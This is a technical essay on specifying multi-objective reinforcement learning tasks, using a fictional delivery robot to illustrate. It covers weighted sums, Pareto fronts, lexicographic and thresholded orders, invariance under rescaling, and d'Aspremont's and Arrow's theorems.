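# Arbitrary choices that remain in Pareto and lexicographic specifications

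## From one weighted sum to Pareto sets and priority orders

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, and standard methods need exactly one such number at each step. But most practical tasks involve several objectives. A delivery robot, for example, should avoid collisions, make many deliveries and use little electricity. To combine these objectives into one number, the designer must decide how many extra deliveries would make up for one collision.

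Two other kinds of specification don't need that exchange rate. The Pareto approach discards a policy only if some other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the lexicographic approach, the designer ranks the objectives by priority, and a lower one counts only when all the higher ones tie. Both approaches still leave the designer with choices that change what the robot does.

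### Policies and their value vectors

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, and a reward function. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the multi-objective version, whose reward function returns k numbers at each step, one for each objective. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value on objective i is the expected discounted return

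$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_{i,t+1}\right]$$

where $r_{i,t+1}$ is the reward for objective i that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. The k values together form the policy's value vector, $V^{\pi} = (V_1^{\pi}, \dots, V_k^{\pi})$. Collisions and energy use enter with a minus sign, so that a larger value is always better.

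Suppose that a company has five candidate policies for its delivery robot. The robot and its numbers are fictional.

| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 shifts | Deliveries per shift | kWh per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 34 | 7 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 9 |
| E | 15 | 28 | 6 |

Each shift is one run of the task, and the figures are averages without discounting.

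The company could also let the robot choose its policy at random. Running B on half of the shifts and C on the other half would give 7.5 collisions per 1,000 shifts and 32 deliveries per shift, a combination that none of the five policies offers. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a case where a randomised policy beats every deterministic one, but adds that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation in practice because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. Unless stated otherwise, the company must choose a single row of the table.

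### The weighted sum and its exchange rates

A scalarization is any function that turns a value vector into one number. The commonest is the weighted sum,

$$u(V^{\pi}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i V_i^{\pi}, \qquad w_i > 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. The ratio $w_i / w_j$ is an exchange rate, the amount of objective j that the designer treats as worth one unit of objective i. With k objectives there are k − 1 free rates, because the rates of the other objectives against any one objective determine all the rest.

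A weighted sum of the robot's three objectives has two free exchange rates. Let one collision cancel out p deliveries and one kilowatt-hour cancel out q deliveries. A policy's score is then its deliveries minus p times its collisions minus q times its kilowatt-hours, all per shift. At q = 1, D has the highest score when p is below about 133, C when p is between about 133 and 400, B when it is between 400 and 2,250, and A when it is higher. At q = 3, B has the highest score when p is below 1,750 and A when it is above, so neither C nor D comes first for any p.

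### Why designers find the weights arbitrary

Objectives usually come in different units. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, accept a weighted sum when every objective has a monetary value, but point out that designers more often deal with a mix of quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, use the term "objective calibration problem" for the difficulty of putting objectives on suitable relative scales, and they consider some relative scale unavoidable. If they are right, a method without weights still has to include a scale somewhere else.

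Watching the robot doesn't settle the matter either. Its logs can show the rate at which the available policies trade one objective for another, but not whether the trade is worth making. Moving from B to C, for instance, yields 4 more deliveries per shift and 5 more collisions per 1,000 shifts, or 800 deliveries for each extra collision, and uses 2 kWh more per shift. The logs can't show whether 800 deliveries are worth a collision. Hayes and colleagues note that if all the objectives are goods for sale on an open market, their prices supply the weights. Electricity has such a price, but a collision with a pedestrian has no comparable one, even though courts and insurers put figures on injuries.

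Designers tend to find weights by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. All eight teams that described the process had started with a linear function and then adjusted its weights or components until the trained car drove satisfactorily.

Knox and colleagues also worked out what the finished weights implied about safety. They calculated the mix of completed trips and halfway crashes that a reward function scores the same as staying parked, and converted it to kilometres per collision. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash above staying parked, and none required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world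 safety hardly matters. The others are harder to excuse, though lenient penalties have a practical use, since a learner that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by not moving at all. The designers used the weights both to state the task and to help the learner along, and had apparently not checked the resulting exchange rate between completed trips and crashes.

Hayes and colleagues object to the procedure itself because it samples a few weightings and stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best one available. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results; the second tried several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies. They also argue that an engineer who fixes the weights beforehand makes assumptions about the preferences of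 the people who ought to decide, such as a government that manages a reservoir. The engineer also has to guess how the weights will affect behaviour, since doubling the weight on power output, for example, need not double the power.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) stress in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that small changes can also matter a great deal. For the robot with q = 1, counting a collision as equal to 140 deliveries instead of 130 moves the choice from D to C and cuts collisions from 40 to 10 per 1,000 shifts. A company would probably have no firm opinion on whether 130 or 140 is correct.

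Even a designer who knows exactly what behaviour they want may fail to find weights that produce it. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Roy tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights produced an agent that complied. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that complied and also did well at reaching the goal. With all three, none of the 343 did. Some of these failures may be due to the learning algorithm, which is not guaranteed to find the best policy for a given reward, but a designer searching for weights by hand has to deal with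 that problem too.

Weighted sums are still the norm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. Most of the functions were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly tuned the coefficients. According to *SAW* (2026), standard practice for training language models with several rewards, such as correctness, formatting and safety, is also to add the rewards with fixed weights.

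*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) observes in its literature review that a single reward may be able to represent the desired behaviour and still require the designer to know the right trade-offs in advance. Defenders of a single reward therefore cannot remove this difficulty by appealing to the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising one expected total reward can express any goal.

### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

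Some comparisons need no exchange rate. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$V^{\pi'} \succ_P V^{\pi} \iff V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi} \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_j^{\pi'} > V_j^{\pi} \text{ for some } j.$$

The Pareto front consists of the policies in the available set Π that no available policy dominates:

$$PF(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{there is no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ with } V^{\pi'} \succ_P V^{\pi}\}.$$

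Mone and colleagues call these policies the Pareto set and use "front" only for their value vectors. Using "front" for both is harmless as long as no two policies share a value vector.

B dominates E because it has fewer collisions, more deliveries and lower energy use. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, because each step from A towards D adds deliveries but also increases collisions and energy use. These four policies form the Pareto front. The company can discard E whatever it thinks a collision is worth, but it still has to choose among policies that range from 1 to 40 collisions per 1,000 shifts.

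Every weighted sum with positive weights has its maximum on the front, but the converse does not hold because, as Roy explains, weighted sums reach only the convex parts of a front. If C made 31 deliveries per shift instead of 34, it would still be on the front, since B makes only 30. Yet at every pair of exchange rates, B or D would outscore it. A designer would therefore never find C by searching over weights, but would see it by asking for the whole front. That means choosing from a longer list, and Hayes and colleagues warn that a front often contains infinitely many policies, especially when policies may randomise.

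### Priorities, limits and slack

A lexicographic order shortens the list by filtering the policies one objective at a time. Starting from the full set $\Pi_0 = \Pi$, each step keeps only the policies that do best on the next objective:

$$\Pi_i = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : V_i^{\pi} = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} V_i^{\pi'}\}.$$

With collisions first, the robot gets policy A. Since no other policy ties with A at 1 collision, deliveries and energy don't affect the result. Roy notes that a strict order narrows the options so severely at each step that it would not scale to many conflicting objectives.

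In a constrained problem the designer maximises one objective subject to thresholds $d_i$ on the others:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_1^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \ge d_i, \quad i = 2, \dots, k.$$

If the company wants as many deliveries as possible with at most 10 collisions per 1,000 shifts and at most 8 kWh per shift, the answer is C. Many algorithms for such problems attach a multiplier to each constraint, raising it while the agent violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise. The multipliers act as weights, so the calculation still uses exchange rates, but the algorithm finds them from the limits the designer set.

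Tercan and Prabhu combine thresholds with priorities in a thresholded lexicographic order. Every objective except the last has a level $\tau_i$ beyond which improvement no longer counts, so the comparison uses $\min(V_i^{\pi}, \tau_i)$ in place of $V_i^{\pi}$. If the company treats any figure up to 10 collisions as equally good, then A, B and C tie on collisions, and C ranks first on deliveries. The constrained problem gives the same answer here, but the results differ when no policy can reach the level. With a limit of half a collision per 1,000 shifts, the constrained problem has no solution, while the thresholded order returns A, the policy that comes closest.

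Slack relaxes a priority order differently. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced a model with slack because a strict order can be too rigid: it rules out even a large cost reduction in return for a minimal risk. In the notation of Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, each filter keeps every policy within $\varepsilon_i$ of the best:

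$$\Pi_i = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} V_i^{\pi'} - V_i^{\pi} \le \varepsilon_i\}.$$

Setting every $\varepsilon_i$ to zero restores the strict order. A slack of 4 collisions keeps both A and B, and B then ranks first on deliveries. Tercan and Prabhu use travel time to distinguish a slack from a threshold. "At most 20% slower than the fastest route" is a slack because the limit depends on the fastest route, whereas "within 30 minutes" is a threshold because the limit is the same whatever the alternatives are.

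### The choices still open

The company put collisions first in each of these priority orders, but it arrived at A, C or B depending on its other decisions. Changing units, for example from kilowatt-hours to joules, would not change any of these results as long as the company also converted its limits and slacks.

To arrive at one policy, the robot's designers must decide which quantities count as objectives and how to measure each one. If they rank the objectives, they must choose the order. They must also choose the level of any threshold and the size of any slack. Their software needs a tolerance for treating values as tied, because estimates from a finite number of shifts are almost never exactly equal. Where rewards arrive at different times, the designers need a discount factor, and Skalse and colleagues allow a separate one for each objective. If the designers have computed the Pareto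 front, a person or rule still has to pick between A, B, C and D.

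## What rescaling an objective does and does not change

The delivery company could express policy B's safety record as 5 collisions per 1,000 shifts, one collision every 200 shifts, or, if no shift has more than one collision, a 99.5% chance of a collision-free shift. The choice of figure doesn't affect the Pareto front or the winner under a strict priority order, but it can change which policy wins under a weighted sum.

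### Why the front stays the same

Give each objective i its own function $\varphi_i$ and replace every value $V_i^{\pi}$ by $\varphi_i(V_i^{\pi})$. Each function must be strictly increasing, which means that a larger input always gives a larger output. One policy then dominates another after the replacement exactly when it did so before:

$$V^{\pi'} \succ_P V^{\pi} \iff \big(\varphi_1(V_1^{\pi'}), \dots, \varphi_k(V_k^{\pi'})\big) \succ_P \big(\varphi_1(V_1^{\pi}), \dots, \varphi_k(V_k^{\pi})\big).$$

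To prove this, take any two values a and b of the same objective. If a > b, then $\varphi_i(a) > \varphi_i(b)$. If a = b, then $\varphi_i(a) = \varphi_i(b)$, and if a < b, then $\varphi_i(a) < \varphi_i(b)$. These are the only cases, so a ≥ b exactly when $\varphi_i(a) \ge \varphi_i(b)$, and a > b exactly when $\varphi_i(a) > \varphi_i(b)$. The definition of dominance uses only such comparisons, so every policy dominates the same policies as before. The front therefore contains the same policies, although their value vectors change.

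A strict lexicographic order has the same property. The policies with the largest $V_i^{\pi}$ in any set also have the largest $\varphi_i(V_i^{\pi})$, so each filter keeps the same policies.

The company therefore doesn't have to choose a unit for energy, or decide whether to count from zero or from what an idle robot uses. It also doesn't have to choose the curvature of a scale, which determines how large one improvement is relative to another. Measured in collisions per 1,000 shifts, going from 5 to 1 is a smaller improvement than going from 40 to 10. Measured in shifts between collisions, it is a larger one, a gain of 800 compared with 75. Neither the Pareto front nor a strict priority order depends on which measure the company uses.

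The word "strictly" matters because a function that is flat somewhere creates ties. If the company counts no deliveries beyond 30, B, C and D tie on deliveries. B has the fewest collisions and the lowest energy use of the three, so it dominates C and D, and only A and B remain on the front. Capping an objective is therefore a substantive decision, not a change of scale.

Strictly increasing functions, applied to each objective separately, are the only transformations that always keep the Pareto front exactly as it was. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) studies a finite set of options with a payoff in each of several "cases", which can stand for people or for objectives. It shows that the transformations that never push an undominated option off the front, whatever the options are and whichever cases count, are those that treat each case separately,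 with functions that are either all strictly increasing or all constant. Constant functions do not preserve the front because they make all options tie, which lets dominated options onto it.

### What constraints allow

*On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) states the invariance for two objectives without constraints. In *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) prove a version for any number of objectives and constraints and use it to build test problems with known solutions.

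An inequality constraint has the form g ≤ 0. For a limit of 10 collisions per 1,000 shifts, g is the number of collisions minus 10, which is −9 for policy A, −5 for B, 0 for C, 30 for D and 5 for E. The designer may replace g with any function of g that is positive exactly when g is positive. The function need not be increasing, so the designer could replace these five numbers with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. An equality constraint has the form h = 0, and the designer may replace h with any function of h that is zero only when h is zero, such as its square. The designer may still transform the objectives only with strictly increasing functions. The Pareto-optimal policies then stay the same, because the transformed constraints admit the same policies as before and dominance among those policies doesn't change.

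Rescaling may still make the problem harder to solve. Auger and colleagues point out that raising the function x² to a power below one half makes it non-convex, which causes trouble for algorithms that are sensitive to such changes.

For one priority-based training method, *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) proves a narrower invariance that also covers the algorithm. Multiplying each objective's loss by its own positive constant does not change the direction of the method's updates. This holds exactly for one way of normalising the gradients and in the limit for another. The paper also shows that weighted-sum methods don't have this property.

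### How the scale decides a weighted sum

Without energy, the front on deliveries and collisions still consists of A, B, C and D. The company could score each policy by adding deliveries per shift to a safety figure, with equal weight on each. The table shows the totals for four ways of expressing safety. The last row also rescales deliveries, so that on each objective the worst of the five policies gets 0 and the best gets 1.

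| Safety figure | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision-free shift | 20.999 | 30.995 | 34.99 | 40.96 | 28.985 | D |
| Minus collisions per 1,000 shifts | 19 | 25 | 24 | 0 | 13 | B |
| Average number of shifts per collision | 1,020 | 230 | 134 | 65 | 94.7 | A |
| Both objectives rescaled to 0–1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.04 | C |

Every policy on the front wins once, and the front is the same in all four rows.

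The scales produce different winners because they imply different exchange rates. One collision cancels out one delivery in the first row and 1,000 in the second. With energy left out, D ranks first below 200 deliveries per collision, C between 200 and 800, B between 800 and 2,500, and A above 2,500. The 0–1 scale equates a difference of 39 collisions per 1,000 shifts with a difference of 20 deliveries per shift, or about 513 deliveries per collision, which puts C first. The third row has no single rate because its scale is curved. An extra collision cancels out 200,000 deliveries between A and B but only 2,500 between C and D.

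A designer can undo a change of unit by changing the weight. For example, multiplying the collision-free probability by 1,000 gives the same ranking as counting collisions per 1,000 shifts. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the designer specifies the units.

Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* that almost every set of positive weights picks out at most one value vector. In the robot's two-objective problem, only the rates 200, 800 and 2,500 produce a tie for first place. A company that never thought about units would still get one winner, with no tie to alert it that its choice of units had determined the winner.

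*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) warns that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) says it is common to transform the objectives first, for example to a range from 0 to 1. The result then no longer depends on the units and zero points, but the exchange rate comes from the best and worst values on the list. The figure of 513 deliveries per collision comes from the range of the five candidates, not from anyone's judgment of how bad a collision is.

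Developers of generative models face the same issue when they train on several rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then rescales the total, so rewards that vary more have more influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward before adding them, so they have roughly equal influence. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar step for image generators, which subtracts each reward's batch average and divides by its standard deviation.

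*MO-GRPO* proves that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The proof covers changes of unit and zero point but not nonlinear changes, so taking the logarithm of a reward can still change the ranking. Giving the rewards equal influence also sets an exchange rate, since it treats one standard deviation of each reward as worth one standard deviation of any other.

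### Expected values and individual returns

The invariance theorem covers only functions applied to $V_i^{\pi}$, which is already an average over many runs of the task. Applying the same function to each run's return before averaging can change which policy ranks higher. For example, a policy that always returns 10 is better than one that returns 0 or 19 with equal probability, which has an expected return of 9.5. Squaring is strictly increasing for these numbers, and squaring the expected returns gives 100 and 90.25, which preserves the order. Squaring each return and then averaging gives 100 and 180.5, which reverses it.

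Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three places where a designer can apply a function u. Let $\mathbf{G}^{\pi}$ be the vector of discounted returns from a single episode and $\mathbf{R}_t$ the vector of rewards at step t. The agent can then maximise any of

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}]\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi})\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t u(\mathbf{R}_t)\Big].$$

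All three lead to the same optimal policy if u is a weighted sum. If u is nonlinear, they may not.

Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that assigns three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances. On the most dangerous task, the most skilled employee would absorb an average of about 17.5 units a day, while the other two would absorb 28 and 56. The paper uses one curve for daily harm, steepest at a dose of 25, and another for monthly harm, steepest at 400. Based on daily harm, it makes sense to leave the most skilled employee on the dangerous task. But over 30 days that employee would absorb about 525 units, well beyond the steepest part of the monthly curve. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer has to consider both daily and monthly harm, which existing methods don't do.

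*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) offers a rule for choosing between the first two criteria. The function should act on the expected return if the user benefits from many runs of a policy, and on the return of a single run if the user's benefit comes from that run alone. A patient who undergoes a treatment once is an example of the single-run case. The delivery company runs many shifts and might care mainly about averages, but individual shifts also matter if the city would withdraw its permit after any shift with two collisions.

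The probability of a collision-free shift also depends on how collisions are spread across shifts. The first row of the table is based on the assumption that no shift has more than one collision, so C's 10 collisions happen on 10 different shifts. If they all happened on 4 shifts, C would have a 99.6% chance of a collision-free shift, compared with 99.5% for B. With energy left out, C would then dominate B, even though it has twice as many collisions. Replacing the collision count with the collision-free probability would then change the company's objective, because the expected number of collisions doesn't determine that probability.

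A policy that dominates another in expected value can still be the worse choice when individual episodes matter. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes two policies and a user who multiplies the returns on two objectives. The first policy has the higher expected return on both objectives, but the product of its returns is zero in every episode. A user who cares about individual episodes should therefore choose the second policy, even though the usual Pareto filter would discard it.

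### Constants added at every step

Adding a constant to a policy's value is harmless, but adding one to every step's reward may not be. If an episode lasts T steps, a constant c at each step changes the value on objective i to

$$V_i^{\pi} + c \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\right].$$

When all episodes have the same length, the second term is the same for every policy. When lengths differ, a policy with longer episodes gains more from a positive constant and loses more from a negative one.

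Suppose one route takes the robot 10 steps at 0.05 kWh each and another takes 20 steps at 0.02 kWh each. The totals are 0.5 and 0.4 kWh, so the longer route is better on energy. If the designer adds 0.02 kWh to the figure for every step, the totals become 0.7 and 0.8 kWh, and the shorter route is better. Multiplying every step's figure by the same positive number would not change the order, because it multiplies both totals by that number.

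*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a starker example, in which a task ends when the agent reaches a goal. If the designer shifts the reward per step to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal, because the agent collects reward for as long as the episode lasts. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one solution, which is to let each episode continue forever in a final state with zero reward. The designer then has to decide what a step is worth compared with having finished, and this choice of zero point, which the theorem doesn't remove, affects behaviour.

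Some additions at each step are safe. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a theorem from 1999 by Ng and colleagues about extra rewards of the form

$$\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where Φ assigns a number to each state. Designers add such rewards to help an agent learn faster. In the discounted sum, each state's term cancels against a term from the next step, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the agent can't gain anything by going round in circles. In tasks that end, it is enough to set Φ to zero in every final state. The same argument applies to each objective separately, so a designer could use a different Φ for each one without changing the front.

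### Functions that mix objectives

The theorem requires a separate function for each objective. Suppose the company replaces deliveries with "net deliveries", defined as deliveries per shift minus collisions per 1,000 shifts, and keeps collisions and energy as they are. The net figures are 19 for A, 25 for B, 24 for C and 0 for D. B now dominates C and D because it is better on net deliveries, collisions and energy. The front has shrunk to A and B, even though the new figure rises with every extra delivery and falls with every extra collision. Subtracting collisions from deliveries has introduced an exchange rate of 1,000 deliveries per collision.

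Mixing can also reverse an objective. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, start from the observation that when rewards are correlated, a weighted sum counts their shared variation once for each reward that carries it. Their method removes the correlation before adding. For two standardised rewards $z_1$ and $z_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, this replaces them, apart from a common factor, by $2z_1 - z_2$ and $2z_2 - z_1$. If the designer chose weights of 3 and 1, the sum is

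$$3(2z_1 - z_2) + (2z_2 - z_1) = 5z_1 - z_2.$$

The second reward now has a negative weight, so the model improves its score by doing worse on that reward. Olaleye and colleagues derived the exact condition for this reversal. They also observed it in a mathematics task with two nearly identical rewards, where training lowered the one with the smaller weight.

A related difficulty arises when a system learns several rewards from human preferences. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that these preferences determine the rewards only up to certain matrix transformations. The weights a designer assigns to the learned rewards therefore correspond to different weights on the original ones.

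### Which policies a weighted sum can reach

Applying a separate, strictly increasing function to each objective leaves the Pareto front unchanged, but it can change which members of the front a weighted sum can find. If safety is measured in collisions per 1,000 shifts, each of A, B, C and D wins at some exchange rate. If it is measured in average shifts per collision, only A and D can win, whatever weights the company chooses. On these scales, the midpoint between A and D is 30 deliveries and about 512 shifts per collision. B has the same 30 deliveries but only 200 shifts per collision. For any weights, either A or D scores at least as well as the midpoint, and therefore better than B. The same reasoning, with a different point on the line between A and D, rules out C.

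Running A on half of the shifts and D on the other half would produce 20.5 collisions per 1,000 shifts, or one every 49 shifts. Averaging the transformed figures gives 512 because the transformation is nonlinear, and that midpoint doesn't describe anything the robot could do. A weighted sum of the transformed figures is misleading for the same reason.

Curving the scale the other way can let a weighted sum select a policy that no weighted sum of the original figures selects, such as the variant of C with 31 deliveries per shift. If the company squares each policy's collisions per 1,000 shifts, multiplies the result by 0.01 and subtracts it from deliveries per shift, this variant of C scores 30, ahead of B with 29.75, E with 25.75, D with 24 and A with 19.99.

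Neussel and Stein (2026) establish the general rule for smooth functions in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*. When larger values are better, rescaling the objectives with strictly increasing concave functions, whose slope never rises, keeps every reachable policy reachable and may make others reachable. If any of the functions is not concave, some set of policies contains a reachable policy that becomes unreachable. Neussel and Stein require convex functions instead because they minimise their objectives.

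Curello and colleagues prove a matching result for finite sets of options. It includes the reverse case, in which applying a strictly increasing convex function never adds a reachable option and may remove some. Only a straight line is both concave and convex, so changing the unit or zero point is the only rescaling that leaves the set of reachable policies the same in every problem.

A designer could use this by raising costs to a high power. *Convexification of a noninferior frontier* derives lower bounds on the power that lets weighted sums find the whole front. For a finite list of policies, though, Neussel and Stein point out that calculating a sufficient power can take as many evaluations as the number of direct comparisons needed to find the front. With two objectives and five policies, the worst case is 40 evaluations or 40 comparisons. The designer would still have to choose the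 weights.

### Where scale still matters

A threshold admits the same policies after any strictly increasing change of scale if the company converts it along with the values. A limit of 10 collisions per 1,000 shifts becomes a minimum of 100 shifts per collision, and A, B and C still satisfy it. Slack is a difference between two values, so its converted size can depend on the best result. If the best result is A's single collision, a slack of 4 collisions admits any policy with up to 5, which is a slack of 800 shifts per collision. If the best policy had 2 collisions, the same slack would admit up to 6, or about 333 shifts per collision of slack. A company that uses slack must therefore choose the curvature of its safety scale, though it can still change the unit and zero point freely.

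Scale also matters when software approximates the front, because the approximation requires an error tolerance, and when a selection rule measures each policy's distance from an ideal result. Ranking all the policies on the front also requires more information than comparisons on one objective at a time provide.

Rescaling also doesn't determine what the company should measure. If it counts near misses instead of collisions, the front may change. A cautious policy might have few collisions but many near misses, and then no increasing function turns one count into the other. A new discount factor may also change the front, because it can reverse the order of two policies on a single objective, which no increasing function can do.

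## Why a complete ranking needs more than scale-free comparisons

The Pareto front and a strict priority order are the two specifications that don't depend on units and zero points. The Pareto front leaves A, B, C and D unranked, and a strict priority order doesn't account for how large the differences between them are. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, proves that a complete ranking which respects Pareto dominance and doesn't depend on units and zero points must be a strict priority order, so it can't allow compromises between objectives. Luce and Raiffa suggested this result in 1957.

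### Four conditions on the ranking

Let $u \succsim v$ mean that the value vector u ranks at least as high as v. If v also ranks at least as high as u, the two rank equally ($u \sim v$). Otherwise u ranks strictly higher ($u \succ v$). The ranking covers every possible list of k numbers, and it compares two vectors in the same way whatever other policies are available. It must meet four conditions:

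- Completeness: for any u and v, either $u \succsim v$ or $v \succsim u$.
- Transitivity: if $u \succsim v$ and $v \succsim w$, then $u \succsim w$.
- Dominance: if u dominates v, then $u \succ v$.
- Invariance: for any numbers $a_i$ and any positive numbers $b_i$,

$$u \succsim v \iff (a_1 + b_1 u_1, \dots, a_k + b_k u_k) \succsim (a_1 + b_1 v_1, \dots, a_k + b_k v_k).$$

Here $b_i$ changes the unit of objective $i$ and $a_i$ changes its zero point. The designer is not allowed to adjust a weight to compensate for either change.

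In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the dominance condition against recent counterexamples. One apparent exception is an objective on which a moderate amount is best, such as the robot's speed on a pavement. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) recommend redefining such an objective as closeness to the ideal amount.

### The proof

Invariance implies that a comparison depends only on which objectives are better, equal or worse. Suppose that u is better than v on objective i, and that in another pair u′ is better than v′ on the same objective. Setting

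$$b_i = \frac{u'_i - v'_i}{u_i - v_i}, \qquad a_i = u'_i - b_i u_i$$

gives a positive $b_i$ and turns $u_i$ into $u'_i$ and $v_i$ into $v'_i$. The same formulas work if u is worse than v and u′ is worse than v′. If both pairs are equal on the objective, adding a constant is enough. Two pairs with the same pattern of better, equal and worse therefore differ only in units and zero points, and the ranking must treat them alike.

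If we ignore energy, for example, B has fewer collisions and fewer deliveries than C, and A has fewer of both than D. A company that ranks B above C must then rank A above D. It must even prefer 5 collisions per 1,000 shifts and 30 deliveries per shift to 6 collisions and 3,000 deliveries.

Two conflicting objectives can't balance each other out. Suppose that (2, 1) and (1, 2) ranked equally. Then (3, 1.5) and (1, 2) would also rank equally, because the first number is again higher and the second lower. By transitivity, (3, 1.5) and (2, 1) would rank equally too. But (3, 1.5) dominates (2, 1), which is a contradiction. The same objective must therefore prevail in every conflict between the two when all other objectives are equal.

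These pairwise priorities form a single order. If objective 1 prevails over objective 2, and objective 2 over objective 3, then

$$(1, 0, 0) \succ (0, 1, 0) \succ (0, 0, 1).$$

By transitivity, (1, 0, 0) ranks above (0, 0, 1), so objective 1 prevails over objective 3.

Objective 1 also prevails over the other two together:

$$(2, 0, 0) \succ (1, 1, 0) \succ (0, 1, 1).$$

The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) differ only on objectives 1 and 2, and (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) differ only on objectives 1 and 3. Chaining the two comparisons shows that an advantage on objective 1 outweighs losses on both the others. With k objectives, the chain needs one such comparison for each objective on which the higher-ranked vector is worse, and any further advantages only help that vector. If two vectors are equal on objective 1, the same argument applies to objective 2 and those below it, and so on down the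 list, which gives the strict lexicographic order.

Collisions, deliveries and energy use all rise from A to D, so every pair of these four policies has the same pattern. Under the four conditions, the company can therefore rank them only as A, B, C, D or as D, C, B, A, and neither B nor C can come first. A comes first if collisions or energy use has top priority, and D comes first if deliveries do.

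D'Aspremont proves the theorem in a different way that shows what happens to the weights. If the ranking only has to stay the same under separate changes of zero point and a common change of unit, some weighted sum of the objectives decides every comparison between options whose totals differ. If the units can also change separately, at most one weight can be positive. If two were positive, measuring one objective in a small enough unit would make its figures large enough to outweigh the other's and change the ranking.

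A priority order also violates continuity, the requirement that sufficiently small changes in the figures never reverse a strict ranking. If a designer also requires continuity, no ranking meets all the requirements.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's framework

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a closely related theorem about procedures for combining the rankings of a society's members, over three or more options, into one common ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out the conditions. The procedure must handle every combination of individual rankings and always produce a complete and transitive ranking. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the common ranking must put the preferred option higher. The common ranking of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow showed that any procedure that meets these conditions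 has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

*Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden 2024) restates the theorem with dimensions in place of voters. In the robot example, collisions, deliveries and energy use each give a ranking of the policies, and the top-priority objective is the dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't determine how to rank policies that tie on that objective. The stronger dominance condition used above settles this and gives the complete order of priorities.

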